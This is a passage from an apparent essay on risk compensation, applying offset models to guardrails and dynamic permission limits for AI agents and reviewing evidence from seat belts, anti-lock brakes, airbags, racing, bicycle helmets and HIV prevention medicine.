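A guardrail that halves the expected loss per task can then have very different effects:

| Expected loss per task | Tasks a month | Monthly harm | Expected harm if tasks had not changed | Offset fraction |
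|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2, then $1 | 8,000, then 9,000 | $16,000, then $9,000 | $8,000 | 12.5% |
| $6, then $3 | 4,000, then 7,000 | $24,000, then $21,000 | $12,000 | 75% |
| $8, then $4 | 2,000, then 6,000 | $16,000, then $24,000 | $8,000 | 200% |

At $2 a task, the operator already uses the agent for most of the work it could usefully do, so the guardrail adds only 1,000 tasks. At $8, fear of losses had kept 8,000 potential tasks from the agent, and the guardrail adds 4,000 of them. The offset is largest where fear of harm was the main restraint. Harm before the guardrail was $16,000 in both cases, so no one could have predicted which result to expect from the size of the earlier losses.

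For a small improvement, the offset fraction is the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in expected loss per task. In this model it equals q ÷ (b − q), which is 25% when q is $2 and 400% when q is $8. It reaches 100% when q is $5, where total harm is highest, so a small improvement raises total harm when q is above $5 and lowers it when q is below $5. The cut from $6 to $3 crosses this peak, and total harm ends lower than it started.

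The answer changes if each doubling of use adds the same amount of benefit, so that total benefit is a × ln(x) for some constant a. The next unit of use is then worth a ÷ x, and the operator stops where this equals q. At that point x = a ÷ q, so total harm, q × x, equals a. If a is 16, harm stays at $16,000 a month whatever the guardrail does, and the offset is always 100%. Steady losses therefore can't show whether an operator is weighing harm against benefit, as here, or keeping to a target level of risk, as in Wilde's theory.

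A binding cap removes the offset. If the operator may send no more than 2,000 tasks a month, cutting the expected loss per task from $8 to $4 lowers monthly harm from $16,000 to $8,000. The operator would like to send 6,000 tasks but can't. The cap works only if the operator can't switch to larger refunds, which would raise q again.

Moving from 2,000 tasks to 6,000 is still worthwhile for an operator who bears all the losses, because net benefit rises from $2,000 a month to $18,000.

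### When other people bear part of the loss

Suppose the operator bears only a quarter of each loss and customers bear the rest. When the full expected loss is $8 a task, the operator counts only $2 of it and sends 8,000 tasks a month instead of 2,000, which raises monthly harm from $16,000 to $64,000.

If a guardrail halves the loss to $4, the operator's share falls to $1 and use rises to 9,000 tasks. Harm falls to $36,000 rather than the expected $32,000, so the offset is only 12.5%, compared with 200% when the operator bore the full loss. It is smaller here because fear of harm was barely restraining the operator before the guardrail. A low offset fraction therefore doesn't prove that an operator is careful.

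The result also depends on whom the guardrail protects. Suppose the operator and its customers each expect to lose $4 a task. The operator sends 6,000 tasks a month, so each side loses $24,000. A new guardrail halves the operator's loss per task, for example by recovering mistaken payments, but does nothing for customers whose accounts the agent closes by mistake. The operator responds by sending 8,000 tasks a month. Its losses fall to $16,000, while the customers' losses rise to $32,000. Total harm is still $48,000, an offset of 100%, and customers bear more of it. The same concern applies to pedestrians in Peltzman's theory, since they don't benefit from a driver's seatbelt but may suffer if the driver speeds up.

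### What a moving limit changes

Under a fixed limit, the operator bears only the damage a failure causes. A dynamic limit may also take away some of the agent's permissions after a failure, which gives the operator a reason to be careful.

When the expected loss in the worked model is $4 a task and the operator bears all of it, the operator sends 6,000 tasks under a fixed limit and harm is $24,000. If 1% of tasks cause an incident that suspends some of the agent's permissions, and each suspension costs the operator $200 in lost use, the expected cost of a task rises by $2. The operator then sends 4,000 tasks and harm falls to $16,000.

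A guardrail can remove this extra caution. If it halves both the direct loss and the chance of a suspension, the total expected cost of a task falls from $6 to $3. The operator then sends 7,000 tasks, and harm is $14,000 instead of the $8,000 it would have been at the old workload, an offset of 75%. Under the fixed limit, the same guardrail lowers harm from $24,000 to $16,000, an offset of 33%. In this example, the dynamic limit leads to less harm both before and after the guardrail but has a larger offset, so comparing the two limits by offset alone would favor the more harmful one.

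Suspension also has to cost enough to affect the operator's decision. Under AGENTCAP's default settings, an agent that acts every ten seconds can regain its payment permission in about 13 minutes. If such a short suspension costs $10 instead of $200, it adds only 10 cents to the expected cost of a task, and the operator would send 5,900 tasks. But a small, frequent penalty may influence people more than this calculation suggests. Evans observed that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control drivers' speed than the link between speed and death does. Suspension could work the same way if operators notice it and it interrupts work they care about.

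Rewarding people for a clean record is close to what Wilde recommended. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists four ways to lower the risk that people accept: reducing the benefits of risky behaviour, increasing its drawbacks, increasing the benefits of safe behaviour, and reducing its drawbacks. It favours rewards for accident-free work, and cites a review in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved workplace safety, at least in the short term. But under dynamic safety limits, an operator's reward for a clean record is permission to expose more people or money to the agent's mistakes, rather than a reward such as a bonus.

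Operators can also earn the reward by giving the agent easy tasks. The refund agent fails on 0.1% of simple refunds and 5% of disputed ones. Over 500 refunds, its chance of meeting the tianpan.co error limit is about 99% if all are simple, about 43% if 10% are disputed, and below one in a thousand if half are disputed. An operator who wants the wider permission therefore has a strong reason to keep disputed refunds away from the agent until it is promoted, but doing so lowers harm only until then.

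Another way to keep the record clean is to not report problems. The ILO Encyclopaedia calls this the only known side effect of rewarding accident-free work, and says it affects only minor accidents because serious ones are hard to hide. Underreporting minor errors matters more for an AI agent, because those errors make up most of the record used to set its limit. A reviewer who knows that each rejected refund delays the agent's promotion to a higher limit may approve a doubtful one.

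A promotion can lead the operator to believe that the agent is safer than it is. Suppose the expected loss is still $4 a task, but the operator now believes it is $2. The operator sends 8,000 tasks instead of 6,000, and expected harm rises from $24,000 to $32,000. Because the agent is no safer than before, nothing offsets the $8,000 increase.

Some dynamic limits could also behave like Wilde's thermostat because of how their designers wrote the rule. Suppose a limit allows harder tasks when the error rate is below 0.5% and removes them when it is higher, and a guardrail then cuts errors from 0.4% to 0.2%. If the operator uses each new permission, the agent will take on harder work until the error rate is back near 0.5%, so the threshold acts as a target level of risk. If the designers planned for the harder work, this is intended widening rather than an offset, but customers still face about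 as many errors per task as before the guardrail. A fixed ceiling on the agent's permissions, like the one in Shajari's design, would stop the process at a known point.

Narrowing an agent's permissions after trouble works against all of this, because it reduces exposure whether or not the operator becomes more careful. The prospect of narrowing encourages more care beforehand when the operator has more to lose. An operator who plans to replace the agent next month has little reason to protect its record. An agent on the lowest tier has no permissions left to lose, although another failure could delay its promotion.

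## Do drivers take more risks in safer cars?

Whether drivers take more risks depends on the safety device. Seat-belt laws have reduced deaths in the United States with little sign of riskier driving. Anti-lock brakes work very well on test tracks, but researchers have struggled to find a matching fall in crashes on real roads. The evidence on airbags is weaker. The clearest increase in crashes after a safety improvement comes from motor racing.

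### Peltzman's 1975 study

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windshield that resists penetration, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel (Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices.

Peltzman compared the actual death rate with a statistical estimate of what it would have been without the rules. He based the estimate on published figures on deaths and their relation to economic and other variables. In a later interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalled that his research assistant couldn't find any benefit. The abstract of the 1975 paper, reproduced in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, calls the offsets "virtually complete."

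The engineers expected the devices to cut deaths from 120 to 100. Peltzman concluded that deaths stayed close to 120, an offset fraction of about 100%.

However, Peltzman's figure reflects more than driver behaviour. According to his abstract, the engineers expected too much both because drivers respond to the devices and because people would have wanted some extra safety even without the rules. If car buyers would have chosen enough of these devices anyway to bring deaths down from 120 to 110, the rules could prevent only 10 more deaths, and riskier driving could cancel only those 10. Similarly, a law that requires a guardrail most operators of AI agents already use will barely reduce harm, even if nobody gives an agent riskier work.

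Peltzman's data over time also suggested that the rules had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents, as his theory predicts. The pattern did not appear when he compared different places at the same time, though it should have if drivers were endangering pedestrians.

Peltzman's longer report from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), was more cautious. He described the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking by drivers, which is easier to support than an offset of 100%.

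### What the critics found

In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. He also argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important factors, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers didn't match their actual accidents. Peltzman's reply was published with the critique.

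The instability matters because Peltzman's result depends on a prediction of how many people would have died without the rules, which nobody could observe. If the true figure was 120 and the equation predicted 100, that error of one-sixth would hide the whole benefit that the engineers expected.

In *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"* (1977), Leon Robertson argued that Peltzman had used death rates that were too aggregated and were poor proxies for what he wanted to measure. For example, Peltzman counted motorcyclists among the people whom riskier car drivers might kill, but more motorcyclists may die simply because more people ride motorcycles. When Robertson adjusted the model to account for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed the poor proxies, it indicated that the rules had reduced deaths. He found no evidence of riskier driving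 in the regulated cars.

Later researchers mostly agreed that the devices had saved lives but disagreed about whether drivers had responded to them. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers' behaviour offset some of the engineering benefits, but that those benefits appeared to "swamp" the effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

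Peltzman now calls his 1975 paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He told Chicago Booth Review that his critics accept his basic theory of driver behaviour and dispute only how strongly drivers respond. This is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson concluded that the evidence didn't support the theory either.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, but this figure isn't enough to settle whether drivers take more risks in safer cars. The agency's model uses published estimates of each device's effectiveness to calculate how many more people would have died without it. If drivers crashed more often because they felt protected, this kind of calculation could include people the devices saved in those extra crashes without subtracting the harm the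 crashes caused.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat-belt laws gave economists a better test because US states adopted them at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. It compares states that changed their laws with states that didn't, to account for national trends such as better cars. Peltzman couldn't make this comparison because the federal rules applied to the whole country.

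Cohen and Einav separated deaths among car occupants from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts protect car occupants directly, but they can affect the other group only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die when more drivers wear belts.

Cohen and Einav also had data on how many people wore belts. People are more likely to wear a belt when they expect danger, for instance in bad weather, so a simple comparison could show more deaths where more people wear belts, even if belts don't make anyone drive worse. To avoid this, Cohen and Einav looked only at the changes in belt use that followed new laws. A law that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points. A weaker law, which let police fine drivers for this only after stopping them for something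 else, raised it by about 11.

Cohen and Einav found that belt use clearly reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people. They first reproduced some of the earlier results that seemed to show belts making drivers careless, but the effect on other road users became insignificant once they corrected for people's reasons for wearing belts. The research they criticised included work by Garbacz, who had come to accept in the early 1990s that drivers offset safety gains by taking more risks. He had found little or no offset in 1985, and probably changed his view because his newer analyses lacked this correction.

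Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI agents. An operator may add a guardrail because they are about to give an agent dangerous work. A researcher who compared operators with and without the guardrail would then find more harm among those who used it, and might wrongly conclude that the guardrail had made them careless.

The laws saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal estimate was 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, it would have cancelled 46% to 73% of the expected reduction in deaths. The test on pedestrians and cyclists can't completely rule this out, because a driver who speeds alone on an empty road endangers only the people in the car. But the federal estimate may also have been too high, and people who wear a belt only because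 of a law may not benefit from it in the same way as people who already wore one.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the main results and added another 22 years of data, up to 2019. During those years, 21 states replaced the weaker kind of law with the stronger kind. The stronger laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The effect of the weaker laws was smaller and depended on the statistical method.

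In most of their analyses, Anderson and colleagues found no effect of the laws on deaths outside the car. But when they gave more weight to states with more people, moving from a weaker to a stronger law was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions of the analysis. The weaker laws were also associated with more of these deaths when they used one newer method and measured deaths on a logarithmic scale. These results fit risk compensation, but anyone who tries many versions of an analysis should expect a few positive results by chance.

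The timing of the benefit is harder to reconcile with Wilde's theory, which predicts that the benefit would fade as drivers gradually returned to their target level of risk. In one analysis, occupant deaths per mile fell by about 5% in the year a stronger law took effect and by nearly 9% after four years or more. The newer method gave a similar pattern, although the first-year fall wasn't statistically significant. Belt use may have kept rising as people got used to the law, which could hide a slow shift towards riskier driving, but only a small one.

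When Newfoundland enforced a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Instead of studying deaths, Canadian researchers measured drivers' speed, the gaps they left between cars, how they turned across traffic and whether they stopped at amber lights. They made the same measurements in Nova Scotia, which had no belt law at the time. The changes in both provinces were similar, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways. Roadside measurements like these can miss other kinds of risk, such as choosing to drive in a snowstorm.

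### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes are meant to help drivers avoid crashes, unlike seat belts, which protect people during them. When a driver brakes hard, the car's wheels can lock and slide, and the driver can no longer steer. Anti-lock brakes use electronic controls to keep the wheels turning. A driver may notice the difference on a wet road and decide to go faster or brake later.

The best-known test is *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, in which Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. They were testing a prediction from Wilde's theory that anti-lock brakes would not reduce accidents, because brakes don't change how much risk people accept. Random assignment prevents careful drivers from choosing the safer cars, a problem in most research on car safety. The researchers collected accident data from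 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

The two groups had about the same overall crash rate, which Wilde took as support for his theory. But they had different kinds of crashes, and in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998), Evans pointed out that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than the ones they seemed to prevent. He concluded that the brakes probably reduced harm overall. Their benefit therefore appears fully offset when measured by the number of crashes, but only partly offset when measured by injuries or costs.

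The Munich result is also limited because it comes from taxi drivers. They spend far more time on the road than most people, so they have more chances to learn what new brakes can do. They also earn money from driving, which gives them a reason to make quicker trips when their brakes improve. Both differences from ordinary motorists make them more like the operators of AI agents.

Evans, who worked at General Motors, studied seven of the company's models that did not offer anti-lock brakes in the 1991 model year but had them as standard equipment in 1992. People who bought the 1992 models got the brakes whether or not they cared about safety. Evans compared police-reported crashes of the two model years in five states, adjusting for the general difference between newer and older cars.

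| Type of crash | Change in relative risk with anti-lock brakes | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| On wet roads, relative to dry roads | −10% | 3 |
| Involving a pedestrian, relative to other crashes | −22% | 11 |
| Rollover, relative to other crashes | +39% | 16 |
| Hitting the car in front on a wet road | −32% | 8 |
| Being hit from behind on a wet road | +30% | 14 |

Evans used side impacts to estimate how much the cars were driven, so the last two rows assume that the brakes don't affect side impacts. These rows show that a safety device can shift harm from one type of crash to another without making its user more reckless. A car with better brakes can stop sooner than the driver behind expects, and this alone may cause some of the extra rear impacts.

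The rollovers are harder to interpret. Drivers may have gone faster because they trusted the brakes, or they may have steered sharply in an emergency, which they couldn't have done with locked wheels. Crash records can't distinguish the two explanations because they don't show what the driver would have done in the older car.

Evans also summarised earlier research, and the results varied widely:

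- Canadian insurance data showed 9% fewer claims, but the average claim was 10% more severe. Multiplying 0.91 by 1.10 gives almost exactly 1, so the total cost of claims would hardly have changed.
- The Highway Loss Data Institute, which studies insurance claims in the United States, found no change in how often cars crashed or how severe the crashes were.
- An analysis of police-reported crashes per registered vehicle found a 6% to 8% reduction.
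- An analysis of fatal crashes found more risk for people in cars with anti-lock brakes and less risk for other road users.

The last result is the opposite of what we would expect from Peltzman's argument about pedestrians. It makes sense if the brakes help drivers avoid other people but don't protect drivers who lose control. A device's effect on bystanders therefore depends on what the device does as well as on how its user responds.

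Later work gives some direct evidence that drivers change their behaviour in safer cars. The Fraser Institute mentions studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to follow other cars more closely. A shorter gap uses up some of the extra stopping ability, but this finding alone does not show how much of the benefit is lost.

### Airbags and the choice of car

Airbags are a harder case because many early users chose to buy them. People who buy the safest car available may already be the most careful drivers, which would make airbags look better than they are in a simple comparison. But people who drive a lot on dangerous roads also have a good reason to buy airbags, which would make airbags look worse.

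Reason's *Subtle Impact* (1996) reported a finding by the economist Steven Peterson and two colleagues that cars with airbags were in more crashes, including more caused by their own drivers. Peterson's explanation was that airbags let people drive more aggressively without putting themselves in more danger. The article also cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that airbags reduced deaths in front-end collisions by 24% beyond what seat belts achieved. Both findings can be true, because airbags can make each crash less deadly even if drivers who have them crash more often.

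*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed individual drivers to try to account for the fact that people choose whether to buy a safer car. It matched survey answers from 1,307 people in Washington State with official accident records from 1992 to 1996. During this period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 switched to one with anti-lock brakes. The study estimated who was likely to buy each device and how the device affected accidents at the same time.

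They found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to get both devices, but that neither had a statistically significant effect on the chance or severity of an accident. They took this as a sign that people had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Winston and colleagues measured the combined effect of the device and any change in behaviour, without observing how fast anyone drove. An effect near zero could therefore mean that drivers cancelled the benefit or that the benefit was small to begin with. The economists Steven Levitt and Jack Porter found evidence for the second possibility. They estimated that airbags were less effective than generally thought and cost $1.6 million per life saved, compared with $30,000 for seat belts.

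The sample also contained very few serious accidents. Of the 646 accidents in the original data, 614 caused only property damage, 16 caused a possible injury and 16 caused an evident injury or worse. The share of cars with airbags rose from 12% to 32% over the period. At those rates, about a fifth of the 16 worst accidents, or three or four, would have involved cars with airbags. Engineers had expected early airbags to reduce the chance of an injury by 20%, and 20% of three or four accidents is less than one. The researchers might therefore have found no significant effect even if airbags worked as well as the engineers expected and nobody drove differently.

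Anyone who studies AI agents will have the same difficulty with rare failures. If two groups of operators each have three serious incidents in a year, the numbers are too small to show whether one group lost half the benefit of a guardrail. This is another reason to record the work operators assign as well as the harm that results.

### What crash records leave out

Maheshri and Winston, two of the same economists, have since become much more critical of research on car safety, including work that relies on police reports. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026), they argue that most of it can't show what makes people safer. Police reports describe only people who crashed, so they miss the crashes that a device prevents and the drivers who take more risks without crashing.

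They separate the chance of a fatal crash into two parts:

chance of a fatal crash = chance of a crash × chance that a crash is fatal

Suppose drivers have a 4% chance of crashing in a year, and 1% of crashes are fatal. The chance of a fatal crash is then 0.04%. A new device halves the share of crashes that are fatal, but drivers respond by taking more risks, and their chance of crashing rises to 6%. The chance of a fatal crash falls to 0.03%, a 25% reduction instead of the expected 50%, so drivers have offset half of the device's expected benefit. Police reports would still show that the device halves the chance that a crash is fatal.

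Crash tests have a similar gap. In a series of tests that Maheshri and Winston cite, seat belts reduced the risk of death by 45%. But a crash test starts with a crash, so it can't measure whether people wearing seat belts are more willing to drive in a snowstorm. Cameras inside cars can record what happens before a crash, but people may drive more carefully when they know they're being recorded, and the worst drivers may not volunteer.

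Maheshri and Winston trust comparisons of whole states more, because deaths across a state fall when people avoid crashes as well as when they survive them. Cohen and Einav compared states in this way. But researchers need a law or some other change that affects some states and not others, and for many questions there isn't one.

A company's log of AI incidents has the same weakness as a file of police reports. The average incident in the log can look half as severe even as a larger workload increases total losses.

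### Racing drivers

NASCAR, the main organiser of US stock-car racing, made drivers wear head and neck restraints. Pope and Tollison (2010), quoted by the Fraser Institute, found that the rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race went up.

Because the restraint was compulsory, careful and reckless drivers couldn't sort themselves into separate groups. This avoids the main problem with research on airbags. Accidents are also easier to count in racing because they happen in front of an audience. However, a comparison before and after a rule can reflect other changes in cars, tracks and competition from the same years.

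The offset here depends heavily on which outcome is counted. It was small for serious injuries to drivers, because hardly any still occurred. The restraint doesn't help anyone control a car, so it couldn't reduce the number of accidents, and the useful measure there is how many more accidents there were. Similarly, a guardrail that refunds customers after an AI agent makes a mistake can reduce what customers lose, but there may be more mistakes if it makes the operator less worried about them.

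Racing drivers have much stronger reasons than commuters to use up a safety margin by driving faster. A commuter gains very little by arriving two minutes early, while a racing driver who gains a fraction of a second may win the race and the money that comes with it. The racing driver is also worse off if a rival takes the risk first.

Companies that use AI agents can face similar pressure. Suppose two online shops get the same new guardrail, and one then lets its agent approve large refunds immediately. If customers prefer instant refunds, the other shop may lose business unless it does the same, even though its manager might have been happy to keep the extra safety if the competitor had kept it too. Commuters rarely have this problem, because other drivers lose nothing when one person gets to work faster.

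Racing is an imperfect comparison for the use of AI agents. A driver can only gain a place if another driver loses one, so all the drivers can take more risk without gaining anything as a group. Companies can create value by doing more work, so using an agent more isn't necessarily a waste. Drivers can also be hurt in their own crashes, whereas an operator's customers may bear much of the loss when an agent fails.

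Racing shows that safer equipment can lead to more accidents when people compete on performance. A company whose income depends on how much work its agents do is probably more like a racing driver than a commuter, so most of the research on ordinary drivers may underestimate how strongly operators would respond.

### When the driver supervises a machine

Driver assistance resembles an AI agent more closely than a seat belt does, because the car does part of the driving and a person supervises it. Adaptive cruise control keeps a speed the driver sets and slows for the car in front. Partial automation also steers, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Automatic emergency braking usually acts only when the car is about to hit something.

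A driver can respond to these systems by taking more risk or by paying less attention. For example, a driver who would go 70 miles an hour without cruise control might take more risk by setting it to 80, or might keep to 70 but become complacent and gradually stop watching the road. The two can happen together, and researchers usually can't separate them using crash data.

| What changes | In the car | With an AI agent |
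|---|---|---|
| Added risk | The driver sets a higher speed | The manager raises the limit on refunds |
| Added risk | The driver uses the system in heavy rain | The manager connects the agent to a live database |
| Complacency | The driver looks away from the road for longer | The reviewer approves actions without reading them |

To distinguish added risk-taking from complacency, a researcher has to measure both what people ask the machine to do and how closely they watch it. If drivers go faster but pay the same attention, they are taking more risk. If they pay less attention at the same speed, the cause is probably complacency, unless they turned on the system so they could do something else, such as answer emails.

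*Improved safety through improved technical measures* lists six ways in which drivers in the Munich taxi research offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Two are relevant here: some drivers felt safer and paid less attention, and some overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions. The first is close to complacency. The second can lead a driver to choose a riskier speed without realising it, much as an operator might give an agent harder work after a promotion that its record didn't justify. Anti-lock brakes only assist the driver, so a system that takes over more of the work could have a larger effect on attention.

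Emergency braking is less likely to cause either response. A driver may go months without feeling it work, and so may have little reason to drive differently. Drivers can still become less attentive if they expect it to catch their mistakes. A guardrail that blocks an AI agent only in rare emergencies might likewise change an operator's behaviour less than a dynamic limit, which regularly signals to the operator that the agent has done well.

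Maheshri and Winston cite their own 2025 research with a third economist as credible evidence that even low levels of automated safety technology can reduce accidents and deaths. If so, drivers in cars with this technology have cancelled at most part of its benefit. Maheshri and Winston still warn governments against requiring the technology too early on the basis of inflated estimates.

Maheshri and Winston also expect research to become easier once cars drive themselves completely. Passengers will no longer choose the speed or the distance to the next car, so differences in how people drive will no longer confound the data. Passengers will still choose where and when to travel, but Maheshri and Winston think this may matter little if the cars are very safe, since even a badly timed trip would carry little risk.

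The operator of an AI agent is in much the same position as that passenger, but the operator's choices matter more when the agent's failure rate varies a lot between tasks, as it did between simple and disputed refunds.

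## Do other kinds of protection make people less careful?

Researchers have found little evidence that bicycle helmets or HIV prevention medicine make people less careful overall. Face masks do seem to lead people to stand closer together, and there is too little research on computer security to tell. However, many of the studies that found no change were too small to rule out a sizeable one, or compared people who had chosen their own level of protection.

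### Bicycle helmets

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet makes people take more risks even when it can't protect them. They told 80 people that they were in an eye-tracking study, and randomly assigned 39 to wear a fake eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and 41 to wear it on a baseball cap.

Everyone then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned pretend money. The balloon burst at a random point between the first press and the 128th, and players who hadn't stopped by then lost their money for that round. On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed the button 40 times on average, compared with 31 times for people in caps. People in helmets also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking, with 23 out of 40 compared with 19.

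Gamble and Walker suggested that the helmet made people think of safety unconsciously, and so made them more willing to take risks of any kind. If so, a reassuring badge on an AI agent's dashboard might make an operator more willing to take risks unrelated to the badge.

The extra risk was worth taking, though. If the balloon is equally likely to burst at each of the 128 points, a player who plans to stop after n presses earns n × (1 − n ÷ 128) on average. This is highest at 64 presses, so both groups were too cautious. By this rough calculation, stopping at 40 instead of 31 raises a player's average winnings by about 17%.

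Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, objected that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and fitted the headgear themselves, so they could have unintentionally conveyed what they expected. In some types of experiment, such expectations shift results by as much as one standard deviation, which is more than the helmet's effect of 0.59 on the balloon game. Gamble and Walker also didn't report where they found their participants, who may have been students who knew about their well-publicised helmet research. Nobody can tell whether either problem affected the results, but both make the experiment weak evidence.

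Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, ran a similar experiment with 40 people and a different game. Players chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout, such as one that paid either 5 or 6 cents. Helmet wearers did not take more risks overall, and the two groups had almost identical thrill-seeking scores. But helmet wearers chose the riskier gamble about half the time however safe the alternative was, and recordings of their brain activity suggested that they exercised less control over their choices. The lack of an overall difference in risk-taking is weak evidence against Gamble and Walker, because a study with 20 people in each group has only about a 44% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the balloon game.

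Studies of people on real bicycles have their own problems. In *Risk Compensation*, Messiah and colleagues (2012) filmed 587 people who had borrowed bicycles in Bordeaux. Men rode at 19.2 km/h with helmets and 16.8 km/h without, while women rode at about the same speed either way. Messiah and colleagues concluded that men compensate moderately for wearing a helmet.

Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, called this conclusion false because nobody had measured how fast the men rode before they got helmets. A man might wear a helmet at the weekend because he plans to ride fast, and go without one when he rides slowly to work to avoid arriving sweaty. Men wore helmets in only 5.1% of the recordings, so a few unusual riders or trips could explain the difference. Radun and colleagues also doubted that riding 2.4 km/h faster counts as taking more risk,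 since average speeds were less than half the speed limit.

In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) avoided some of these problems by having 35 volunteers ride the same 0.4 km downhill with or without a helmet. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without one, while the others showed no difference. Phillips and colleagues saw this as risk compensation. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018) disagreed in their systematic review, *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, because people who slow down when they lose a helmet won't necessarily speed up when they get one. This matters for dynamic limits, which move in both directions. An operator might become more careful after an agent is demoted without having become less careful after it was promoted.

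Of the 23 studies that Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed, 18 did not support the idea that helmets lead to riskier behaviour, 3 had mixed results and 2 supported it. The two supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One was the balloon experiment. In the other, Walker rode a bicycle himself and found that drivers left him less room when he wore a helmet. *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (Olivier and Walter, 2013) reanalysed Walker's data and found that the helmet made no clear difference to whether drivers passed within a metre.

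The count of 18 to 2 makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Ten of the studies found that people with helmets behaved more safely, but this may only mean that careful people wear helmets. In one of them, children who didn't wear helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale that covered smoking, drinking, bullying and skipping school, none of which a helmet would plausibly prevent.

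Only three of the 23 studies measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet. None of the three found that people who didn't normally wear a helmet rode faster with one. These studies are better evidence than the overall count, although at least two were small. But *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a later study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often.

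When New South Wales made helmets compulsory, the share of cyclists aged 16 or over who wore one rose from 25% to 77% in a year, and cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often. The law affected careful and careless people alike, but some may have stopped cycling, so the cyclists before and after the law may have been different people. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, concludes that helmets probably prevent more deaths and serious injuries than any change in behaviour causes.

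### HIV prevention medicine

Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid getting it. Researchers first tested it in blinded trials, in which participants didn't know whether they were taking the drug or a placebo. Blinding helps researchers find out whether a drug works, but it hides whether people take more risks when they know they are protected.

Suppose that people who know they are taking an effective drug have 50% more sex without condoms. In a blinded trial, nobody knows who has received the drug, so perhaps everyone has 10% more in the hope that they have. Exposure to HIV then rises equally in both groups, and comparing them shows how well the drug works but no sign of compensation, even though people may behave quite differently once their doctors prescribe it. Following each group over time doesn't solve the problem, because participants also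 receive regular counselling about risk. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, conclude that neither kind of comparison can measure compensation in a placebo-controlled trial. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out that participants in the early trials also didn't know whether PrEP was effective, whereas an operator can see that an agent has reached a higher tier.

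In *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, Marcus, Glidden and colleagues (2013) tried to get around the problem by asking participants what they thought they were taking. The trial included 2,499 men who have sex with men and transgender women in six countries. After 12 weeks, 553 participants thought they had the drug, 223 thought they had the placebo and 1,429 didn't know. Those who thought they had the drug were no more likely to start having receptive anal sex without a condom.

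However, only a third of the people who thought they had the drug believed it was highly effective. As a group, they had also reported more partners before the trial than those who thought they had the placebo, 12.8 against 7.7 over three months. A researcher who looked only at behaviour during the trial could have mistaken this earlier difference for an effect of feeling protected.

McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016), in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, randomly assigned 544 men at 13 clinics in England to start PrEP immediately or after a year. The trial was open-label, so everyone knew who was taking the drug. Three men in the immediate group and 20 in the delayed group became infected with HIV, and the infection rate was 86% lower in the immediate group. This figure includes the effect of any riskier behaviour by men who knew they were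 taking PrEP.

Some signs suggested that men on PrEP became less careful. After a year, 21% of them reported receptive anal sex without a condom with ten or more partners, compared with 12% of the men still waiting for PrEP. The total number of partners did not clearly differ between the groups. About a quarter of the men didn't return the one-year questionnaire, so these answers are incomplete.

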